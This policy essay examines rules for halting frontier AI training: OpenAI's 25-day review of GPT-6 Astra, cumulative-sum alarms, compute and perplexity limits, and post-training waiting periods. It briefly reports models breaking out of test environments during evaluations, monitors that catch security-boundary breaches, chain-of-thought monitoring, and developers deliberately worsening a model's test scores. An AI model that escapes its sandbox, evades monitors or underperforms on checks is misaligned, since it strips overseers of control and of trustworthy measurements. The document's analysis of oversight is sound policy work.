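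Small differences in test scores can decide whether a model crosses a fixed threshold. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for the High level, yet the two models scored 90% and 87% on the test it uses for consistency. It also counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model cannot look harmless by declining to answer. Even the scoring therefore puts the burden of proof on those claiming that a model is below the threshold.

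### The 25 days of GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the only one of these cases in which the company paused work because of its doubts. A model reaches the "Critical" level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level, and it announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

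| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level and pauses internal work on Astra that falls short of its new security controls | 0 |
| 18 August | Many Astra tasks are still paused; OpenAI is moving safety and alignment work to the new controls first | 11 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest reinforcement-learning run, which it had put on hold | 21 |
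| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra meets the Critical threshold | 25 |

In those 25 days OpenAI gathered evidence that a quick test could not supply. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and also found and exploited two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

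If OpenAI had waited for this proof, the new controls would have started 25 days later. At a four-month doubling time, a model's time horizon grows by about 15% in 25 days, which is modest compared with the 2.8-fold margin for a six-month lag. Acting early mattered more for security, because an attacker could have stolen a weakly protected Astra on any of those days.

The pause was also narrower than a halt rule would require. OpenAI kept using Astra where the controls were in place. It restarted the large run because new safeguards were ready, four days before it announced its conclusion about Astra's level. Some of the delay came from an earlier two-week pause in certain training after the Hugging Face attack.

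OpenAI applies the same standard to internal alerts. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page staff when a model seems to have broken a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

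### Delay against false alarms

Acting on doubt gives earlier warning but more false alarms, a trade-off statisticians have studied since factories began checking their output for faults. In a change-detection problem, measurements arrive one at a time and their typical level shifts at an unknown moment. A good procedure raises the alarm soon after the shift and seldom before it. With the same measurements, lowering the alarm threshold shortens the expected delay but raises the rate of false alarms. Reducing both requires better or more frequent measurements.

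The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test, now a standard procedure, in 1954. After each measurement, the tester subtracts a reference value from the score and adds the difference to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the tester resets it to zero. The test signals an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level.

Suppose a developer tests each weekly checkpoint of a model on 100 short hacking tasks. Checkpoints below the danger threshold solve 20 on average and those above it solve 30, with a standard deviation of 5. The reference value is 25, halfway between the averages. Suppose also that the model crosses the threshold between weeks 5 and 6.

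| Week | Score | Score minus 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | −9 | 0 |
| 4 | 29 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 19 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | 28 | +3 | 3 |
| 7 | 29 | +4 | 7 |
| 8 | 27 | +2 | 9 |
| 9 | 33 | +8 | 17 |
| 10 | 31 | +6 | 23 |

With an alarm level of 8 on the running total, the developer stops in week 8. A pass mark of 29 or lower on a single score causes a false alarm by week 4, and a higher one delays the stop until week 9 at the earliest. The running total does better here because it adds up several mildly high scores, none of which is alarming alone.

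The next table shows what other alarm levels would do. The averages are approximate and assume that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Alarm level | Result in this run | Average time between false alarms | Average number of weekly tests from crossing to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | False alarm in week 4 | About 24 weeks | 1.6 |
| 8 | Alarm in week 8 | Just over 2 years | 2.3 |
| 20 | Alarm in week 10 | More than 2 centuries | 4.7 |

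Raising the level from 4 to 8 adds less than a week of delay and removes about four-fifths of the false alarms. The tradeoff is much worse with a weaker test. If crossing the threshold raised the average score by only 5 tasks instead of 10, keeping false alarms to about one every two years would mean an average delay of more than six weeks.

OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT agent, that small gains add up, is a cumulative sum done by judgement. A formal version would require knowing what a model just over the threshold would score and having tests whose errors are independent, and developers mostly have neither. If poor elicitation holds down every weekly score, the total never rises, and developers miss the crossing however low they set the alarm level.

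### The argument for reversing the burden of proof

The case for making the developer prove that a model is below the threshold has four premises:

1. A low test score is weak evidence of safety, because better elicitation may reveal more.
2. Proof of danger takes time to gather, and models improve in the meantime. In a February 2026 account of its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that studies of biological risk, such as a laboratory trial it had supported, take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
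3. A late halt can do permanent harm, since nobody can recall a stolen or copied checkpoint, while an unnecessary halt costs time and money.
4. The developer can settle the question more cheaply than anyone else, and it gains from continuing to train while the question is open.

If all four hold, the developer should stop until it has shown that the model is below the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart apply this reasoning to evaluations, proposing to halt development when the assumptions behind a test are poorly justified. For high-risk systems, they want those assumptions to hold "with very high probability".

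Reversing the burden also removes a reason not to test. A developer that never tests has nothing to report under the American state laws, but with the burden reversed it cannot resume training without test results.

The argument depends most on how much worse a late halt is than an unnecessary one. If a late halt does harm H, an unnecessary one does harm C, and the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is p, halting does less harm on average when p is above C ÷ (C + H). If a late halt is 19 times as harmful, the developer should stop whenever the chance exceeds 5%. Someone who thinks it is only three times as harmful would wait until the chance reached 25%. "Cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability and is literally true of almost any capable model, so a law would have to state how much doubt is enough.

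### Objections and replies

Critics can object that nobody can prove that a model is unable to do something, so a strict rule would permanently stop every strong model. Anthropic's experience supports them. By February 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". That month, it also wrote on its policy page that ruling out its lower threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

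The rule can ask for a stated standard of evidence instead of certainty. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model failed a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours, that was enough to rule out both thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's canary thresholds work the same way. This method stops working once models pass the easier tests, as the best ones now do, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic has moved in this direction by writing a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it has crossed the research threshold. Relying on safeguards is reasonable where the danger comes from customers, whom they can block, but it is a poor answer to theft because a thief can remove them.

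Frequent false alarms may also erode trust, until officials and the public ignore a real one. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI, but Anthropic reports a similar problem. Its precautionary approach protected its own models, but the uncertainty behind it made "a weak external case" for action by the rest of the industry. Precautions also affect ordinary users. Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that their filters sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security work in OpenAI's case.

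Separate alarm levels would reduce the damage, with a low one that triggers extra safeguards and a higher one that halts training. Developers should also publish how each alarm turned out. Astra's appears to be the only one of these classifications that a developer has settled publicly, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others were false or how much to trust the alarms.

The most serious objection is that developers control the evidence. They choose the tests, run them, and decide how much doubt is enough to act on. Stelling and colleagues found few internal checks on such decisions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Companies can also change the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained its "act as though" rule, and the new version sets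 safety goals that are public but not binding.

Reversing the burden of proof partly solves the problem of developers withholding test results. A developer that needs permission to continue gains nothing by withholding all its results, but it can still present its most reassuring tests and leave out the rest. To prevent this, a regulator would have to name the required tests beforehand, receive the raw results, and have outsiders with access like METR's check them.

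### Who stops, and for how long

A workable rule would apply only to models notably more capable than the last one tested, which Anthropic's 2025 policy defined as four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Once a developer could not rule out a dangerous capability, it would stop any training that could increase that capability and any use of the model outside strict containment. It would have to keep running evaluations, because without them it could not resolve the doubt and end the halt. OpenAI's decision to move safety and alignment work first is a sensible example to follow.

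The few cases suggest that checking for a dangerous hacking capability takes two to four weeks. OpenAI took 25 days to check Astra, and the American government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18. A 30-day limit would therefore be realistic for hacking, though frequent alarms would hold up training. A developer that trained four new models a year and halted each for 25 days would lose 100 days. In biology, where Anthropic's evidence stayed ambiguous even after a laboratory trial, the question could easily remain unresolved after 30 days.

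A rule that halts training when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability needs a default for the period before the question is settled. Keeping the halt in place follows from the argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it could stop a harmless model for as long as a laboratory study takes. A less severe default would let training resume under the strictest controls if an outside reviewer agreed that they were adequate, but would forbid release until the developer had settled the question. The model might become more dangerous in the meantime, so this default suits a developer whose security is good enough to keep the weights from being stolen.

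If only the developer that raised the doubt has to stop, the rule punishes the company that tested most carefully. Any rival whose model does about as well on the same tests should therefore have to make the same showing within the same 30 days.

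## Halting at a measured limit instead of a detected danger

A lower trigger and a stricter standard of evidence both depend on testing the model. A halt rule can avoid testing by using a number the developer can read before or during training. The main proposals use training compute (the number of operations in the training run) or prediction error (how badly the model predicts text). Neither number measures danger, so a rule based on one of them will stop some harmless models and may miss some dangerous ones.

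### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed compute rule is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects a catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. People could keep using existing models.

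| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report before the start, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times the limit in the main ban. A developer that passes it must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents, but does not have to stop training.

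A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to give an international technical body its training code and an estimate of how many operations the run will use, and let inspectors see the data. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. In the fuller text of the training article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, the run counts as approved if the international body doesn't respond within 30 days, though the body can extend the period. During the run, the body can ask for checkpoints, and if they show "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until it considers the run safe.

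Inspectors can pause a run only if they notice a danger, so the testing and recognition lags still apply, though access to checkpoints should shorten them. The ban above 10²⁴ avoids both lags. The developer knows the size of a large run in advance, so inspectors can refuse it before there is a model to test.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a particularly dangerous model, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They also note that several strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, used only slightly more than 10²⁴. Their limit therefore allows new models not far behind those already in use, but it would have banned the training of every frontier model of the time. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

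### Efficiency gains and hidden chips

A fixed compute limit becomes looser every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If the coalition revised the limit only at the treaty's review conferences, held every three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would after three years produce a model as capable as one that had needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimates, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress at once.

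The draft treaty addresses this in two ways. First, the technical body could test new models and lower the limits, and its head could lower them immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. This brings back part of the detection lag, because someone has to notice that smaller runs have become dangerous. Second, the treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. If this worked, the limit would loosen much more slowly, but the restriction is the hardest part of the treaty to check, because inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to learn what thousands of researchers are working on.

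Checking compute is easier because large runs need thousands of specialised chips. The draft would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Running at full speed, 16 of these chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only about 73 days to perform 10²³, so a group with an unmonitored cluster could break the ban on further training of an existing model.

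A large hidden cluster would be a much bigger problem, because 10,000 H100s at half speed would take a run past 10²⁴ operations in under two and a half days, faster than most inspectors could react. The treaty therefore depends on finding the chips before a run starts, and Scher and colleagues accept that this gets harder as chips spread. They say an agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the political will does not yet exist.

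### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed limits based on log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. An industry standard would define the first limit and what developers must achieve before passing it, and further limits would follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

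Nobody has to detect a dangerous capability for the halt to apply, because the condition for going further concerns monitoring. He expects unknown capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and a rule that depended on a test to reveal them might depend on a test that nobody had written. He also expects current methods of auditing models to get worse while AI speeds up research on pre-training, possibly as soon as 2027.

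A developer can know a model's log-perplexity almost as early as its training compute. Well-established formulas relate a model's size, data and training compute to its prediction error, so a developer can forecast log-perplexity before a run. During the run, it can measure log-perplexity at every checkpoint with little extra compute. A new algorithm may make the forecast wrong, but the checkpoint measurements would show the improvement, while a count of operations would not.

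Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, who writes as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, and who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, called perplexity a natural metric for limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

### What log-perplexity leaves out

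Pachocki himself listed the measure's main weaknesses, according to Free Press Journal. The most practical is that companies use different test texts and training data. They also split text into tokens differently, which distorts the average. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit.

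Suppose a model using OpenAI's tokens scores 0.91, about GPT-4's level, on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total error of 910. If another company's model predicts the same text equally well but splits it into 1,300 tokens, its average error is 910 ÷ 1,300, or 0.70. A common limit of 0.70 would then stop a model no better than GPT-4. Dividing the total error by the number of characters avoids this. If the text has 4,000 characters, both models score about 0.23. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes a normalised score that deals with the same problem. Several people who defended Pachocki's proposal told Davidmanheim that such an adjustment was easy and that OpenAI had not yet proposed a specific rule.

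An agreed test text is harder to choose. OpenAI measures its models on its own code. On a text like that, a company that trains mainly on code would do better than one that trains mainly on scientific papers, even if its models were no more dangerous. Mowshowitz would at first accept figures that cannot be compared across companies, because he cares most about how each company's models change over time. A limit relative to each company's own past models would avoid the comparison, but it would favour whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect.

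Log-perplexity also doesn't correspond to particular tasks, so a limit at 0.70 might come too early for one danger and too late for another. It would be too late for some hacking abilities, since OpenAI saw major gains in hacking below 0.8.

A more serious problem is that perplexity does not reflect gains from reasoning methods. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 would also have allowed GPT-5.2, since their scores barely differ. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a separate limit on post-training, but he did not propose one.

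The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model can reach. Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so this floor is above zero. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the removable error. If it were 0.66, the same fall would remove 60%. Pachocki warns that progress will appear to slow near the floor while small gains may bring larger leaps in intelligence. Successive limits would therefore have to get closer together, by an amount that nobody can yet calculate.

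### Compute and perplexity compared

The table uses MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations for compute and, since Pachocki named no limit, an assumed one of 0.70 for log-perplexity.

| Question | Training compute | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| When is the reading available? | Before the run | As a forecast before the run, then at each checkpoint |
| What growth does it miss? | Better algorithms, data and scaffolds | Post-training and scaffolds |
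| How could a developer cheat? | Use hidden chips or under-report the run | Make the model worse at the test text |
| Who can check? | Inspectors with access to the chips | Anyone who can run the model on an agreed text |
| Which harmless models would it stop? | Probably many | None that OpenAI has described, as its models have not reached 0.70 |

Neither measure covers all of post-training. The MIRI draft would count post-training operations, but that count doesn't measure how much ability they add. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the draft would ban further training only if it used more than 1% of the original compute, and the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically used less than that. Neither kind of rule covers scaffolds or prompts.

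A limit on perplexity would give developers a reason to score badly, the reverse of the usual incentive to cheat on a benchmark. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, suspects that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could sabotage its score on a known text, but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate. A regulator could keep the text secret and compare the score with one predicted from the model's size and compute. A surprisingly bad score would be grounds for an inspection, though it might also come from an honest mistake in training.

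Cheating on compute is harder because it means hiding physical equipment that uses a lot of electricity. The draft also closes an accounting loophole for developers who save computing power by training with less precise numbers. It would count the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

Outsiders need different access to check each number. A government can look for data centres without a company's help, but checking log-perplexity requires the model itself, or at least the probabilities it gives to each token. An embedded evaluator could quickly check every model it knew about but could not show that the company had no others, so a perplexity limit would also need some control of chips.

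Each measure covers part of what the other misses, so a regulator could use both, refusing runs above a compute limit and stopping a smaller run if its log-perplexity fell below an agreed level. A new algorithm that made a small run unexpectedly powerful would then probably show up in the perplexity score. Stein-Perlman also objects that if companies keep improving their algorithms during a halt, they can catch up as soon as it ends, or a thief can use the improvements elsewhere. Combining the two measures would not solve this problem. He would rather cap computing power in a way that also slows research. MIRI's research restrictions address the same problem more intrusively.

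### The case for waiting for a demonstrated capability

A measured limit can stop models that are not dangerous. Training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times MIRI's limit, yet OpenAI could not get the model to its "High" danger level in biology or hacking even by training it for that purpose. A rule that waited for a demonstrated capability would have allowed this model. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

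Waiting also gives a regulator a reason it can explain to a court or the public, because "the model took over a test network" describes a harm and "the run used 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations" does not. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do once it has access to other software. He would instead test checkpoints in isolated environments to see which tasks they complete and whether they stay within their permissions. Anthropic also prefers capability tests, although Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a concrete metric.

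MIRI's reason for a low limit, that nobody knows where the danger begins, supports a limit of 10²³ as well as one of 10²⁴, and it gives no reason ever to raise the limit. MIRI's conditions for lifting the halt, such as a years-long record of solving problems in making AI pursue the goals people intend, could take decades to meet. Pachocki's milestone sounds nearer, but Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

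Because of the detection lag, a demonstration of danger can come too late. If tests are quarterly and take a month to run and analyse, up to four months can pass between a model crossing a danger threshold and the test result. A 100-day training run can finish in that time, leaving a complete model that somebody could steal. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on training is enough only while no dangerous model exists, and that afterwards governments would also have to police how people use the models, which is much more invasive. The tests that O'Shei recommends would help with dangers that somebody has thought of, but not with the unknown capabilities that Pachocki expects.

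This reply justifies stopping before the danger, but not any particular limit. If a capability grows smoothly and good tests for it exist, a trigger set below the danger threshold on those tests also stops training in time, and it stops fewer harmless models than a compute limit would. That may be possible for some kinds of hacking. The case for measured limits is stronger for capabilities that arrive suddenly or that nobody is testing for. Even then, a limit can be too high or too low, so the regulator would have to revise it as it learned what models just below the limit could do.

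## Compulsory waiting periods after training

A compulsory waiting period lets a training run finish, then forbids some uses of the new model for a fixed number of days while evaluators study it. A limit on compute or log-perplexity, by contrast, can stop a run that would have been harmless. The waiting period applies whether or not anyone has found a danger, so it can prevent some harm during the detection lag, but only harm from the forbidden uses.

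### What Amodei proposed

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out five principles for American law on frontier AI. One is a waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. In the extreme case, each model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks models cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

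Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a clause that would bar anyone, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The clause does not specify what the new model must be more capable than.

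The government would also be able to block a model's release, and its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions. This halt rule depends on somebody detecting the danger, and the waiting period gives officials time to do that before the model helps build another one.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety work is exempt. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times).

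On 11 November, before the essay came out, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a stricter rule that would forbid all internal use of a new checkpoint except safety testing. The post also cites an idea from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, to let only models trained at least nine months ago do AI research.

| Rule | Length | Forbidden during the wait | Still allowed |
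|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, extendable | Using the new model to make future frontier models more capable | Testing, safety research and other uses of the new model; any research with older models |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | The same | The same |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | Further training of the new model; any research with older models |
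| AI Futures Project's idea | 9 months | All AI research with the new model | AI research with older models |

As worded, Amodei's clause would let a company sell the new model or use it for customer support during the wait, unless another rule prevented this. The company could also start training its next model on schedule, provided that it used only older models to help.

### How much time a wait buys

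Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait after training would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They ran the AI Futures Project's latest simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. The delays are modest because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

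A simpler calculation shows why a waiting period delays a company's research by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did. In 60 days with the new model, a company does what would have taken 90 days with the old one. If it has to use the old model for those 60 days, it falls 30 old-model days behind, which it makes up in 20 days once it can use the new one. The 60-day wait therefore delays its research by 20 days. In general, a wait of w days delays research by w × (1 − 1/s) days per model, where s is the speed-up from the new model.

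| Speed-up from each new model | Time lost per model, 14-day wait | Time lost per model, 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days |
| No research possible with the old model | 14 days | 60 days |

The losses add up over successive models, so the total can exceed the length of one wait. Häggström's estimate corresponds to the last row. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, and that no progress happens during the waits, so Anthropic's 14-day waits would total 84 days of delay. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and the simulation gives less than half that delay.

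Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The calculation partly supports him, because the wait delays progress more when each new model speeds up research more. But the delay per model is never longer than the wait, so a fixed wait slows this feedback loop without stopping it.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, obtained similar figures. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. This only weakly confirms Gould and Bostock's result, since both estimates come from the same group's modelling. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

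His figures rest on two assumptions he calls generous: the rule starts in January 2027, and it covers every small improvement to a model. A law that took a year to pass, or that covered only large jumps in capability, would gain less time. The results also depend on how much of the progress comes from AI. If computing power and human researchers matter more than they do in the simulation, taking away the newest model slows a company less.

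In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not delay those capabilities that long. In their results, each day of waiting beyond the 14th adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a year's delay would require a wait of about six months. This extrapolates far from only two points, but it suggests that the agency's power to extend the wait matters more than the choice between 60 and 90 days.

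Delaying the start of a training run gains even less time. Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued during the postponement and will offset part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

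### Whether evaluators could finish in time

For a halt rule, delay itself matters less than whether evaluators can find a dangerous capability before the wait ends. The table compares the three waiting periods of 14, 60 and 90 days with the time comparable work has taken and with the delays in the 2026 incidents.

| Work or delay | Days | Shortest wait that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's access to Claude Opus 5.5 (ten business days) | about 14 | 14 days, with nothing to spare |
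| American controls on Claude Fable 5, from order to lifting | 18 | 60 days |
| OpenAI's check of whether GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level | 25 | 60 days |
| A four-week round of outside tests | 28 | 60 days |
| METR's study of the pace of development at Anthropic | 78 | 90 days |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 83 | 90 days |
| First break-in by Claude to public disclosure | 91 to 120 | None |
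| Break-ins by Gemini to public disclosure | 110 to 140 | None |

Fourteen days is too short for most of this work. It would cover a single quick evaluation but leave no time to repeat a doubtful result or tell a regulator. Amodei claims only that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Lifland thinks 14 days is "non-negligible" and a good way to practice for a longer wait.

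The margin calculation for a lower trigger allowed one month for testing, half a month for reporting and a month and a half for a decision. A 90-day wait covers those three months almost exactly. The calculation also allowed three months for the longest gap between rounds of tests, but the wait need not include that gap because the end of training can start a round. A 60-day wait would end a month before the order, unless officials acted as quickly as they did over Claude Fable 5.

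Claude's break-ins probably stayed hidden because nobody had read the logs, and a longer wait would not have changed that. A law imposing a waiting period would have to require tests during it. Amodei's plan includes mandatory outside testing, along with a company risk assessment whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins. Mowshowitz supports both but doubts they would be effective, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much.

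Some problems may also take longer than 90 days to appear. annawang suggests lengthening the wait as models improve, because faults in large groups of agents, very long tasks or models with lasting memory are hard to find in a short test. Every version of the rule allows testing, which can itself be dangerous, as the break-ins during evaluations in 2026 showed.

### Checking compliance from outside

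Nobody outside a company can see which model its researchers are using, or for what. annawang proposes identifying each model by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights. The developer would file the hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, and the waiting period would start on the filing date. An auditor who later found a model in internal use could calculate its hash and look up the date. The auditor would not need a copy of the weights to register the filing, and nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash.

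If a training run lasts 100 days and the wait is 60 days, staff can use a checkpoint filed on day 70 from day 130, and the finished model, filed on day 100, from day 160. Any further training changes the hash and would restart the wait, so a practical law would have to define when two checkpoints are similar enough to share one, which annawang leaves open. The proposal lets the developer train the next checkpoint during the wait, because a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

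Hashes cannot reveal a model that the company never filed. Finding one would take someone with access to the company's systems, such as an embedded evaluator. But Mowshowitz notes that companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies.

Amodei's version would be harder to check than annawang's. An auditor can see whether a model is running, but under Amodei's clause the auditor would have to judge whether each use was capability research or safety research. The two overlap, since a tool that finds faults in training code for a safety team would also help the people building the next model. A ban on all internal use except testing is cruder, but would cause fewer disputes.

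A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them "significantly" better than the last. To prevent this, annawang proposes comparing each new checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so that small gains add up until the rule applies. A company that wrongly claimed a model was not covered would face a penalty.

### Rivals that do not wait

A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial", with the American companies only a few months apart. By that standard, a 90-day wait might erase Anthropic's whole lead, if it had one. Häggström objects that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.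 Amodei's reply is to put the rule in law, which would slow all the American companies together.

A law requiring a waiting period would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If Chinese progress continued unchanged, a delay of 126 days would use up about two-thirds of a six-month lead. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on using AI to automate research to shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. Holding back releases would shrink it less, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

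Amodei's clause does not delay releases. If a company sold its new model during the wait, a foreign rival could use it for research before the company's own researchers could. Extending the wait to releases would remove this advantage but reduce the company's revenue. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei would instead restrain China directly by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and protecting model weights.

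Lifland accepts the wait as a first step but considers the approach too weak. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. Representative Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei regards a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

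The choice of method is also disputed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is open to capping the computing power companies spend on AI research, but would rather block models whose safeguards have not kept up, because that rewards companies for building safer models. Lifland prefers the caps, which, like other measured limits, do not depend on detecting a dangerous capability.

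### The effect on smaller firms

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams let incumbents shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also objects that Amodei's plan includes nothing on how to control the officials who could block a model.

The complaint that waiting periods burden newcomers is weak for most small firms, because they build on other companies' models and train nothing that the rule would cover. annawang adds a minimum level of capability below which no wait applies. The complaint is stronger for a firm trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for auditors and keep its best model out of research while its investors waited. The law could spare such a firm by comparing its model with the best in the industry instead of with its own last one.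 But a firm just behind the leaders could then use a dangerous new model immediately, so the exemption should cover only models well below the frontier.

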